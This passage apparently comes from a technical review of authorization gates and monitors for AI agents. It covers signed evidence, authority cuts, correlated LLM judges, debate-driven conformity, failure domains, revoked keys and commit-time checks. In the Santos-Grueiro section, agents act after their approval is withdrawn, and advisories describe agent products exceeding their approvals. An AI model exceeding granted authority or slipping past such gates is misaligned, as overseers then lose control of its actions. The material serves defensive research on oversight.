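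| He and Yu | No harmful actions in 390 trials | 30 safe actions, for lack of evidence | 5–27 ms, without collecting evidence |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 14 of 60 damaged files | 0 of 35 sound files | Not reported for the checks |
| Sanayei and colleagues | 3% of faulty runs | 2% of clean runs | 30 seconds, at a cost of $0.21 |
| Zhao and colleagues (LoopSkill) | Not measured | None of 7 correct solutions completed the process | No run finished within 30 minutes |
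| Pang and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | 9 hours in one case, including waits for people |

He and Yu's system allowed zero harmful actions, which is unsurprising because they built the scenarios around faults it can detect. The comparison with simpler gates is more informative. A gate that checked only the agent's permissions allowed 180 harmful actions. A second gate that also checked the current state of the database allowed 30, all in a scenario where several sources shared a hidden fault. This second gate completed 120 actions without harm, as many as the full system. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking current evidence, and the full system's additional checks helped only in the shared-fault scenario.

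The full system could also ask for missing evidence. Without this ability, it completed 90 actions instead of 120, which is a practical reason to defer a request that lacks evidence instead of denying it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' results show that a gate's makers can easily overestimate it. An earlier round of tests had found 47 faulty gates in code that had already passed review. Many of these gates passed files when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. After repairs, the gates caught all 171 damaged files of that kind. The researchers then tried a new kind of damage, removing a document's contents but keeping its structure, and the same gates accepted 14 of 60 files (23%). One gate accepted a data-processing agreement that had every required heading but no text underneath. These gates inspect the work directly instead of checking signatures, so in the deployment example the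 weakness would be in the CI service, and the signature on its result would still be valid.

Sauron's results are much better, and its mistakes are mostly harmless. On a separate set of 2,586 criteria that people had judged, it disagreed with them 65 times. In 48 of these cases it read the criterion more strictly than they did, and only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed. But Sauron reads the harness's record of the run, so it could miss an event that the harness left out. It also treats a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before reaching a verdict. That is sensible when the verdict decides whether to grant a permission, but if developers use the verdicts as training rewards, as Sanayei and colleagues suggest, the model would be penalized for work that Sauron hadn't finished checking.

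A gate could require a favourable verdict from Sauron in addition to the signed facts. This can add wrong refusals, but Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring a model's verdict as an extra condition can never increase wrong acceptances, however bad the model is, because the other conditions still have to hold.

LoopSkill is the clearest warning that controls can prevent agents from completing work. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20 tasks. With an independent reviewer, it solved 11 of the 19 that could be scored, and with LoopSkill's full set of controls, it solved 7 of 19. None of the 19 runs with the full set of controls reached the end of the process, so even the correct solutions did not get through. The most common obstacle, in 8 runs, was a report that did not match the work in the required way, often because the model had chosen the wrong digest or field name. Another 6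 runs failed at the start because of problems with identifiers. The gate correctly rejected mismatched records, but most of the mismatches were clerical.

The study is small, and the researchers cut it from 140 runs to 60 after seeing interim results, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The loss occurred because LoopSkill required the model to assemble strict records itself, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that software should compute the identifiers and digests instead. In Salfeld-Nebgen's protocol, the sources write the attestations and the worker only passes on an identifier. This should avoid most of the errors in assembling records, but nobody has tested it.

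Pang and colleagues' audit is the only evidence from a commercial product. Five changes reached the stage where the system ties approval to an exact version of the code. Three went on to a test release and two stopped. In one case, a new version appeared after testing, so the system discarded the old approval and refused to reuse the old test results. That case took 8 hours and 59 minutes from plan to test evidence, including more than two hours lost because the system accepted only the exact approval phrase and a person's first reply contained other text as well. The extra text may have been a condition or a friendly remark, and a program cannot safely distinguish the two. The audit has no comparison with ordinary development, so it does not show whether the gates prevented any errors or slowed the work overall.

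### Do gates make routine work too slow?

A gate's decision itself adds little delay, although LoopSkill seems to confirm the objection that an agent working at machine speed will spend its time waiting at gates. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gate evaluated its policy and recorded the decision in at most 0.03 milliseconds, while a typical call to a language model takes seconds. He and Yu's 5 to 27 milliseconds include checking signatures and writing to disk.

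Collecting the evidence takes longer, but much of that work would happen even without a gate, since most teams test and review a change before they deploy it. The CI service can sign a result it already has for the same build. The worker can also contact all the sources at once, so if the tests take ten minutes and the scan takes three, it waits ten minutes instead of thirteen. *Before Agents Act* (2026) treats collecting evidence as a separate scheduling problem.

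A worker can also obtain permission early. In *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), an issuer approves one exact action in advance and signs a short-lived pass. When the worker is ready, a local gate compares the final action with the pass and marks the pass as used. This shortens the wait at the moment of action, but the total amount of checking stays the same. The method gives the same protection as a full decision on the spot only if the original approval was sound, the gate can observe every fact the policy depends on, those facts are still current, and nobody can use the pass twice.

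Most actions do not need a gate. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the overhead may be disproportionate for routine operations and governs only the actions that an organization has marked as high-risk. The worker in the deployment example can edit files, run tests and discard drafts freely, and it needs to pass the gate only to change what customers use. LoopSkill put its controls on every handoff inside the task, which probably explains much of the delay. Someone still has to classify the actions correctly, and He and Yu point out that even reading data can have serious consequences if the data is confidential.

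The objection is strongest for actions that are consequential and frequent, such as thousands of small refunds a day. A single permission could cover many actions within limits, as Ada's authority covers any payment up to $50,000. But a limit on the amount is not enough, because each refund also requires evidence that the particular customer returned the product. He and Yu therefore allow a permission to cover a variation of an action only if the same evidence would justify it, and their prototype cautiously requires a new decision whenever the request changes. The shop's returns system would have to sign a statement for each refund, which a computer can do quickly, while a manager approves the overall limit once.

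## Combining several sources

The deployment gate relies on one source for each fact, so a broken or compromised scanner could let a dangerous build through. Adding a second scanner helps only if it is often right when the first is wrong.

### When a second source helps

Suppose that each scanner misses the problem in 1% of vulnerable builds and that the gate requires a clean result from both. If their errors are independent, a vulnerable build gets past both scanners 0.01% of the time. More generally, if two sources have the same error rate p and their errors correlate at r (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), then

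P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

At a correlation of r = 0.6, about 0.6% of vulnerable builds get past both scanners. That is sixty times the rate for independent scanners and not much better than the rate for a single scanner. Such a correlation is plausible if both scanners download the same list of known vulnerabilities, because neither can find a flaw missing from the list.

A second scanner also causes extra refusals. If each scanner independently raises a false alarm on 2% of sound builds, the gate will refuse about 4% of them. A second source is therefore worth having mainly when it observes the fact by a different route, as a second writer does when it keeps its own record of a run.

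### The authority cut

Error rates are a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker chooses which sources to corrupt. For this case, the authority cut that Zhu and colleagues used in their experiment is more helpful. It is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a false proof that the policy accepts. A policy defines one or more *qualified groups*, each a set of signers whose joint signatures are enough. The authority cut is the size of the smallest one:

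authority cut = min |Q| over all qualified groups Q

The last column of the table shows how many signers must be unavailable before the policy blocks a legitimate request. This column is not part of their definition.

| Policy | Qualified groups | Authority cut | Absences that block a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer, A | {A} | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of A, B and C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 2 | 2 |
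| Finance officer and line manager | {finance officer, line manager} | 2 | 1 |

The last two policies have the same cut but differ in practice. If each signer is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, the two-of-three rule can be met 99% of the time and the rule with two named roles only 90%. But the two-of-three rule gives an attacker three pairs to choose from. Named roles can also bring different knowledge, which the cut does not measure. The finance officer knows the budget, and the line manager knows whether the trip took place.

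The easiest route to approval determines the cut. If a director may approve a payment alone in an emergency, the cut is 1, however many signatures the ordinary route requires. Signatures on different facts do not raise the cut for any one of those facts. In the deployment example, three systems must sign, but the cut for the scan result is 1 because an attacker with a vulnerable build that has passed its tests and review only needs to compromise the scanner.

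The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Different parties control the signing credentials, and nobody can forge or share them.
- Honest signers do not sign unsupported false claims.
- Compromised signers can sign any well-formed false claim.
- The gate cannot look up the truth for itself.

Zhu and colleagues add that a replayed proof or a compromised verifier also invalidates the result. The cut limits which false proofs can exist, but not what a model requests.

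The first assumption probably fails most often. If three managers each have a key but one administrator can reset all their passwords, an attacker needs only that administrator. The same is true of three agents whose keys are stored on one server. Whoever calculates the cut should therefore list everyone who can use or replace each key, and count the parties in control instead of the keys.

The second assumption excludes honest mistakes. Two scanners with the same outdated list can sign the same false result even if neither is compromised, and a cut of 2 does not protect against this.

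### Why agreement among agents is weak evidence

A cheap way to get more opinions is to ask more AI agents. If their errors correlate, though, five opinions are worth less than five. The *effective sample size* expresses this as the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. If each judge's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors correlates at r, the average of N judges has variance

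(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The average of n independent judges has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For five agents at r = 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the value cannot exceed 1/r. A hundred agents at r = 0.6 would count as about 1.7.

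Several studies have measured r for language models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers.

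| Panel | Judges | r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Judge configurations from several families (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

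GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. It may help somewhat, since in *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall, so agreement carries some information, but much less than the near-certainty nine independent votes would give. A few of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because the reference answers were the majority views of 100 people, and people disagree on some of the questions.

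The effective sample size does not predict accuracy. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three-model panel had an effective sample size of only 1.4 judges, but its majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, which had an effective sample size of 3.8. A developer who wants the best answer should start with the best judges, then use the effective sample size to decide how much extra confidence their agreement deserves.

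### What discussion does to independence

Agents that discuss a case before voting become less independent. In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) model a round of discussion as each agent moving a fraction γ of the way towards the group's average:

new error = (1 − γ) × old error + γ × average error

If discussion introduces no new errors, it multiplies each agent's distance from the group average by 1 − γ and leaves the error of that average unchanged. With five agents, r = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, one round raises r to about 0.87 and lowers the effective sample size from 1.5 to 1.1.

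Convergence among agents before they vote can defeat a rule that requires unanimity. Suppose that five independent agents are each wrong 30% of the time. All five will be wrong in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of cases. If they first converge completely on the group's average, they will always be unanimous, so three votes are in effect enough to satisfy the rule. They will then be wrong whenever at least three of them started out wrong, which happens in 16.3% of cases.

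Real models converge quickly when they see one another's answers. In Shu (2026), *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces with usable answers in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. At least one model had dissented from about two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts before the discussion, but after three rounds all the wrong verdicts were unanimous.

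Some of the rise in unanimity came from asking the judges twice, and persuasion was not the main cause. When Shu asked them to reconsider without showing them anything new, unanimity rose 80% as much as it did in the full debate. Showing them the other judges' verdicts without the reasons brought this to 92%.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of debate from that of reconsidering alone in three small open-weight models. Copies of each model either debated or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reconsidering alone, and improved accuracy over a simple initial vote by about one point at most. For one of the models, 65% of the answers that changed during debate were already settled before the agent wrote any reasoning of its own, compared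 with 22% when it reconsidered alone. An agent's written reasons for joining the majority are therefore poor evidence that it weighed the arguments. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents used 57% more tokens when given one another's reasoning, but their majority accuracy was 77.35% with or without it.

A gate that uses several AI reviewers should collect their verdicts before they see one another's, and add any outside evidence then. Shu tested this by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Replacing the vote before the judges debated corrected the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 cases. Replacing it after the debate corrected none, because changing one of seven votes can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three.

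No voting rule lets reviewers establish more than their shared evidence supports, even if they are fully independent. For example, ten agents that read the same test report can establish what it contains, but not whether the tests ran.

### A database that stops answering

He and Yu therefore count the sources of the readings instead of the agents who interpret them. Their main example is again a database failover, here with three copies of the data. One copy, the *primary*, accepts changes, and the others, the *replicas*, follow it. The primary stops answering queries. If it has crashed, the right response is to promote a replica. But if a network fault has cut off a primary that is still working, promoting a replica would leave two primaries accepting different changes, a condition known as *split-brain*.

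To tell these faults apart, the gate needs readings from separate *failure domains*, which are groups of sources that one fault or compromise can make wrong together. Repeating the query or asking five agents to interpret the lack of response cannot distinguish them. The three domains in the example are the ordinary query path, a separate management connection to the machine, and a store that records which copy is currently authorized to act as primary. Two health checks over the same network path would belong to a single domain.

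An agent can propose a promotion by submitting *proofs*, chains of approved rules that lead from signed readings to a conclusion. The gate checks every step and traces each proof back to its readings and their failure domains. It then finds the largest number of proofs that have none of these in common. Suppose that three readings, e₁, e₂ and e₃, come from three domains and support three proofs:

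- Proof 1 uses e₁ and e₂.
- Proof 2 uses e₂ and e₃.
- Proof 3 uses e₁ and e₃.

Every pair of proofs shares a reading, so the count is 1, not 3. Five agents that each cite the same unanswered query also get a count of 1, while a single agent with three proofs from three separate domains gets 3.

If the rules are sound, a policy that requires k disjoint proofs can tolerate k − 1 faulty domains. If the conclusion were false, each proof would contain at least one false reading. Since the proofs share no domains, these readings would come from k different faulty domains, which is more than the k − 1 assumed.

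### Keeping every explanation that has not been refuted

A crash or a network fault could explain the primary's silence, so the gate also keeps a list of possible explanations. It removes an explanation only when k disjoint proofs refute it, because otherwise a single faulty sensor could eliminate the true one. It permits an action only if the action is safe under every remaining explanation.

| Explanation | Safe actions |
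|---|---|
| The primary has crashed | Promote a replica, investigate, wait |
| A network fault has cut off a working primary | Reroute traffic, investigate, wait |
| The primary is healthy | Reserve capacity, investigate, wait |

With k = 3, the incident proceeds as follows:

1. The ordinary query path reports that the primary is silent. There is only one disjoint proof for promotion, and the crash and the network fault both remain possible.
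2. The only actions that are safe in both cases are to investigate and to wait. The gate refuses the promotion and takes read-only measurements through the other two domains.
3. Both confirm that the primary is down. There are now three disjoint proofs for promotion and three against each of the other explanations, so the gate permits the promotion.

The gate has to compare all the remaining explanations at once. If the safe actions under three explanations are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each pair of explanations shares a safe action, but no action is safe under all three.

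The example requires all three domains to report, so if the management connection is also down, the gate will not promote a replica even after a real crash. An operator could set k = 2 to avoid this, but two faulty domains could then cause a wrong promotion.

The guarantee also depends on a correct map of the failure domains, a complete list of explanations and sound rules. If each of three domains is wrong 1% of the time and their faults are independent, all three are wrong at once one time in a million. A one-in-a-thousand chance that all three depend on the same power supply would be a thousand times larger, so checking the map would be a better use of effort than buying a more accurate sensor.

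### From blocking everything to useful actions

In their first pilot, He and Yu gave five models 40 incidents, 19 of which called for action. Strict checking permitted no unsafe actions, compared with three when the models debated. But it also blocked all 19 useful actions, and the system carried out none of the 549 investigations the agents requested.

The gate had rejected 140 of 284 proofs, including 95 valid ones. The prototype had discarded the valid proofs because the agents that submitted them had voted to wait or investigate. The researchers separated the proofs from the votes, gave agents a fixed vocabulary for submitting proofs, and let the gate carry out read-only investigations. They also wrote an optional program that derives any conclusion the agents have overlooked. The table excludes incidents designed to break the system's assumptions.

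| Test | Useful actions permitted | Unsafe actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with strict checking | 0 of 19 | 0 of 40 |
| Pilot replies, with valid proofs kept regardless of the vote | 5 of 19 | 0 of 40 |
| Pilot replies, with investigations and overlooked proofs added | 19 of 19 | 0 of 40 |
| 36 new incidents, live models with investigations | 9 of 9 | 0 of 31 |
| The same 36 incidents, five runs of three agent line-ups | 133 of 135 | 0 of 465 |
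| 12 further incidents, one model, 20 runs | 60 of 80 | 0 of 220 |
| The same 20 runs, with overlooked proofs added | 80 of 80 | 0 of 220 |

Investigations made the biggest difference on the 36 new incidents, where without them the live models completed only four of the nine useful actions. The zeros on these incidents are less impressive than they look, because the gate had permitted one unsafe action in an earlier test on the same set with scripted agents. It had combined readings from before and after a change in the system, so the researchers added a check for this and wrote further incidents.

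The program that adds overlooked proofs recovered all 20 useful actions that the model had missed in the last set of incidents, but it also had a serious drawback. In an extra incident with a deliberately faulty rule, the model had not applied the rule in any of 20 runs, which hid the fault. With the program, the gate permitted the unsafe action in all 20. He and Yu consider the earlier protection luck, since other models readily applied the same rule, and they leave the program off by default.

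The five repeated runs also tested whether more agents help. One Claude Sonnet agent with access to all the readings completed 43 of 45 useful actions, and both failures were on the same incident. Two different five-agent teams completed all 45 but cost about three to four times as much. Safety was the same in all three setups, as expected if safety depends on the readings and not on the number of agents.

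Other tests, with scripted agents, support the two main rules. When one faulty domain was enough to eliminate an explanation, the gate permitted 6 unsafe actions in the pilot's 40 incidents. When the gate no longer required disjoint proofs that an action was needed, unjustified but harmless actions rose from one out of five to all five.

On a real database cluster, the approach added less. After a crash, promotion took 57 to 67 seconds, compared with about 10 for the cluster's own failover software. That software also prevented split-brain in every trial. He and Yu acknowledge that a simple program reading the same three signals would have promoted a replica after the same crashes. The gate did refuse a promotion after someone withdrew the authority for it. However, all the database's components ran on one virtual machine, so the test could not show how the failure domains would behave on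 separate hardware.

He and Yu labelled every benchmark themselves, and operators must supply the rules and possible explanations for each kind of system. The results are good evidence that the program enforces its rules, but weaker evidence that those rules would cover an unfamiliar system's faults.

### Five classes of independence

Readings from separate domains can establish that a server is down, but other claims need a reviewer's judgement. Koch sorts reviewers into classes by how separate they are from whoever did the work. The table's last column applies these classes to a second AI reviewer.

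| Class | Requirement | A second AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| I0: self-check | Same agent and context | The coding agent rereads its own change |
| I1: separate context | A fresh context | A new session reviews the change without the earlier conversation |
| I2: separate role | A separate verifier with protected requirements or tests | A review agent uses tests that the coding agent cannot edit |
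| I3: separate authority | An authenticated party that cannot modify the work, the policy or the criteria | A different prompt or model is not enough |
| I4: separate organization | A separate qualified person, team or entity, where the rules require one | A second call by the same team does not qualify |

A fresh context is still useful because it removes earlier conversation that might bias the reviewer towards the original answer. Moving from I1 to I2 depends on access rights, because a separate reviewer role adds little if the coding agent can rewrite the reviewer's tests. Koch sets the minimum class for each critical claim rather than for the whole task. A team might accept I1 for code style but require I4 for the safety of a medical device.

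These classes describe who controls the review, but they don't measure how often two reviewers make the same mistake. Two companies could meet a requirement for organizational separation by each using a frontier model to review the same code, even if their models share many errors. A test suite run by the coding team may catch faults that both models miss, although the team has no organizational independence. A policy for an important claim should therefore specify the reviewer's class and also require a different kind of evidence.

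### When authoritative sources disagree

More sources mean more disagreements, so the policy has to specify how to handle them. Leaving this to a language model is risky. When Schuster and colleagues gave models the option of answering that a conflict between two tables could not be resolved, most models still chose one table in the majority of cases.

The gate can first check whether the disagreement affects the decision. If one service reports test coverage of 94% and another reports 91%, both figures are above the floor of 80%, so the deployment can proceed. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) applies a similar test when a record changes during an agent's work. An agent about to issue a refund of 80 can still do so if its limit is lowered to 90, but not if it is lowered to 50.

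Where the disagreement does matter, a fixed order of precedence works well if one source is preferable for a known reason. For example, an official licence register should prevail over a website's copy, which may be out of date. However, if scanner A always prevails over scanner B, an attacker needs to compromise only scanner A, and the authority cut is back to 1.

Precedence can also favour the wrong source. In an example from *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a parent asks for safe medication instructions for a daughter. The clinic's record rules out ibuprofen, but the parent suspects that the clinic mixed in another patient's record and says that a pediatrician recommended the drug. Pharmacy records show repeated purchases of ibuprofen, which support the parent's account of what the child took but do not show that it was safe. Ranking official records first would favour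 the disputed record. Avoiding ibuprofen is the cautious answer here, but the same ranking would be dangerous if a misfiled record had approved a drug the child could not tolerate. The paper recommends verification, with safe arrangements in the meantime.

A further query is most useful when it goes to a different failure domain and its answer would differ depending on which explanation is correct. If two scanners disagree about a build, running the first one again will probably give the same result. Asking which vulnerability list each scanner used might explain the difference. If one list is a year older, the gate can request a new scan with the current list.

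If no query can settle the matter in time, the gate should refuse the action. Any required source can then block an action, so one faulty scanner could stop every deployment. A two-of-three rule reduces this problem because two sources would have to be faulty to force a wrong approval or prevent a correct one.

Checking a sensor or register cannot settle every conflict. *MELD* (Lovén et al., 2026) describes a protocol for merging different agents' memories. In one example, a claim that a company must delete customer data after two years contradicts another claim in the shared memory. The protocol links the two claims without choosing between them, and Lovén and colleagues leave open which should prevail. A gate could refuse to delete the data because deletion is irreversible, but keeping the data might break the law. The policy therefore needs to name a person to decide and set a deadline.

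## When a validly signed fact is false or out of date

A decision can be wrong even when every signature verifies and every source has the authority to make its statement, because a fact was false, has changed, or has little to do with what the user wanted. When two sources disagree, the gate can at least detect a possible problem, but these errors often occur without any disagreement.

### Mistaken, deceived and compromised sources

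A scanner with an outdated list of vulnerabilities produces errors, which its owner can fix by updating the list and scanning again. Attacks are harder to notice because the source may seem to work normally.

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a family of open-source tools for web developers. All of them carried valid provenance. According to SLSA (2026), the attack took three steps:

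1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured workflow ran their code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, and the official release process later loaded them.
3. During the release, the malicious code copied a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to obtain valid signatures and publish the packages.

The provenance listed the correct repository, build service and workflow, so a policy that checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages. The build service had accurately recorded where the build ran, but the build included the attackers' code. The signatures met only SLSA level 2, and the isolation required at level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache.

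Checks outside the signature could also have helped. The runs that published the packages had ended in failure, so an alert on packages from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. An independent party could have rebuilt the packages from the same source code and compared the results. Neither check protects against malicious source code that a reviewer has approved.

Two months earlier, attackers had taken over Trivy, an open-source security scanner of the kind that supplies the "scan was clean" fact in the deployment example. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for build pipelines to malicious code. This code stole passwords and keys, then ran the real scan, so users saw the usual output. The scan result may well have been correct.

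The theft matters for a gate because a scanner often runs alongside other tools. A compromised scanner that can read the CI service's signing key can also forge test results. The two sources then share a failure domain, even though they sign different facts with different keys. Identifying the scanner by its digest can protect a pipeline against redirected labels.

### What revoking a key repairs

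After a theft, the owner revokes the key so that gates stop accepting new signatures made with it. This works only if the owner finds every stolen credential. Aqua replaced credentials on 1 March after an earlier intrusion but missed some. The attackers used their remaining access for the attack of 19 March and returned on 22 March.

Signatures from before the revocation are harder to handle. Under Schrock's draft, a revocation voids only signatures made at or after its effective time, so honest earlier evidence remains valid. Only an outside record, such as an entry in a public log, can show that a signature was made before that time, as with Sello's receipts. Brömme notes that such an entry shows that a statement existed by the time of the entry, but not its exact creation time.

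A revocation's effective date also matters. If a thief copies a key on 1 March and the owner notices on 19 March, a revocation effective from 19 March leaves 18 days of forgeries valid. A revocation effective from 1 March invalidates them, but it also voids the source's genuine statements from those days, which the source must then check and sign again. For high-risk actions, the earlier date is usually better.

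An organization cannot use a stolen root key, which certifies other keys, to announce the key's replacement, because the thief could sign a rival announcement. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, therefore call for distributing the new root through a separate channel, preserving records from the suspect period and reassessing decisions made during it. Schrock's draft lets a relying party accept a new root if enough organizations it already trusts endorse it, but without such a policy the gate keeps refusing.

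Gates also have to learn of revocations. They can query a live service or receive a signed notice that they can verify offline, which Schrock (2026) proposes in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*. A revocation notice never goes out of date, but a statement that a key is *not* revoked covers only the moment when someone checked. A gate that has received no notice therefore cannot conclude that the key is good.

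### A licence revoked between check and use

An honest source with a secure key can still sign a fact that changes a minute later. In the prescription example, suppose the licence register signs a statement at 12:00:00 that the prescriber's licence is valid. The gate checks the evidence at 12:03:00, and the prescription takes effect at 12:03:04. The table shows what happens if the register revokes the licence before the gate's check or just after it.

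| Safeguard | Licence revoked at 12:01:00 | Licence revoked at 12:03:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation expires after five minutes | Prescription issued | Prescription issued |
| Attestation expires after one minute | Refused | Prescription issued |
| Gate queries the register at 12:03:00 | Refused | Prescription issued |
| System rechecks the licence in the same step as the action | Refused | Refused |

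With a one-minute expiry, the worker needs a new attestation signed after 12:02, and the register will no longer sign one. A short expiry therefore means more requests to the source. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests checking for revocation or getting a new attestation immediately before acting.

A query reduces the gap to a few seconds but makes every prescription depend on the register being online. Li and Xia recommend deciding in advance whether an unreachable service leads to refusal or to a time-limited fallback. If the gate uses the fallback, it should record how old the last known status was.

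Only the last safeguard closes the gap completely. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) explains that a check protects a change to a record only if the check and the change form one *atomic* step, meaning nothing can happen between them. This is easy when one database holds both the permission and the record, but harder when a licence register and a prescribing system belong to different organizations.

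Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a *reservation* for this case, a short-lived pass for one exact action, like the passes in ZeroGate. The service that holds the permission issues it, and the service that carries out the action marks it as used in the same step as the action. If the pass lasts for τ seconds and each service's clock is accurate to within ε seconds, then

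time from issue to action ≤ τ + 2ε

A ten-second pass with clocks accurate to 0.1 seconds therefore allows at most 10.2 seconds. But a pass issued at 12:03:00 would still permit the prescription after a revocation at 12:03:02. To prevent this, the register would have to be able to cancel passes, or the two systems would have to coordinate every action. So a reservation has the same weakness as a short expiry, although it covers only one action and can be used only once.

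Santos-Grueiro tested several safeguards on agents that changed support tickets while a separate service held the approvals. Checking only that the ticket was unchanged missed every withdrawn approval. Rereading the approval before the action caught withdrawals made before the reread, but the change went through in all 15 runs where the withdrawal came later. The reservation stopped the change in all 15 of its runs, but the withdrawal always came before the service issued the pass, so these runs did not test the weakness just described.

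### One complete justification at the moment of action

The facts behind an approval may also have changed, so rechecking the approval alone is not enough. Santos-Grueiro's rule, *commit-time authorization*, requires one complete justification at the moment an action takes effect: there must be a live permission for that exact action, the facts it rested on must still hold, any required earlier steps must be complete, and the branch of work the action belongs to must not have been cancelled.

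All the parts must come from the same justification. Suppose a manager approves build 7, and the team then replaces it with build 8. The manager approves build 8 as well but later withdraws that approval. A gate that checks each condition separately can find a live approval (for build 7) and a signed record that an approval matches the current build (the one for build 8). Both records are genuine, but no live approval covers build 8. In symbols, where J is a justification and c a condition, the gate should require

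∃J ∀c: J satisfies c

and the faulty gate checks only

∀c ∃J: J satisfies c

The rule also avoids needless refusals. If one manager withdraws an approval but another has separately approved the same build, the action can still go ahead.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for such faults in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a change, for example after someone had rewritten the approved script. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't indicate how common the problem is in other products.

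An agent can make its own approval out of date. In one test, all five models sent two changes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first change created version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, carried out the second change anyway.

To test whether agents notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro told them to act only while their approval and its conditions still held, then changed one of these during the task. The table shows how often they completed the task without authority. The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some requests.

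| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Without a notice, many of these errors were unavoidable, because the agents could not see that someone had withdrawn the permission. The results with the status tool are more worrying, because every model except GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in at most half of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36. A notice worked much better, but it cannot help if the change comes after the agent has sent its final request.

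Compared with a more direct implementation of the same policy, Santos-Grueiro's program for selecting a complete justification added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds. Both versions made the final check, so this figure excludes the time that check takes. Competition for the same record was a bigger problem. When sixteen workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the version in the other fifteen requests out of date.

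### A new signature on old data

An atomic recheck does not help if the source has old data. Schrock's draft separates four points in time that can be confused when only one timestamp is recorded. In this example, a company copies its personnel records into a staff directory every day at 06:00, and a registry uses the directory to sign proofs of authority. Ada, the chief financial officer from the earlier example, leaves the post on Monday at 09:00.

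| Time | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | When someone last checked the underlying source | Monday 06:00 |
| Effective | When the change took effect, according to the source | Monday 09:00 |
| Signed | When the registry issued the proof | Monday 12:00 |
| Evaluated | When the gate used the proof | Monday 12:01 |

The signature is one minute old, but the information is six hours and one minute old. A gate that accepts any proof signed in the last ten minutes would let Ada release a payment three hours after leaving the post. Schrock calls this "freshness laundering". The draft forbids a registry from entering the time of signing as the time of its last check unless it checked then. If it made no check, it must leave the status out rather than enter "not revoked".

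The gate should therefore apply its limit to the age of the observation. With one update a day, a four-hour limit would make the proofs usable only between 06:00 and 10:00. The company could accept day-old data for small payments and have the gate query the personnel system directly for large ones.

The directory doesn't receive the effective time until Tuesday at 06:00. An auditor who later sees only the effective time might conclude that the gate ignored Ada's departure. The observed time shows that the gate used Monday's data, and that the company needs to fix the update schedule or the age limit.

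### True facts and the wrong purpose

A worker can misunderstand the user and request the wrong deployment even when every attestation is genuine. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the gate verifies the conditions for the declared action but doesn't check whether the action matches the user's goal.

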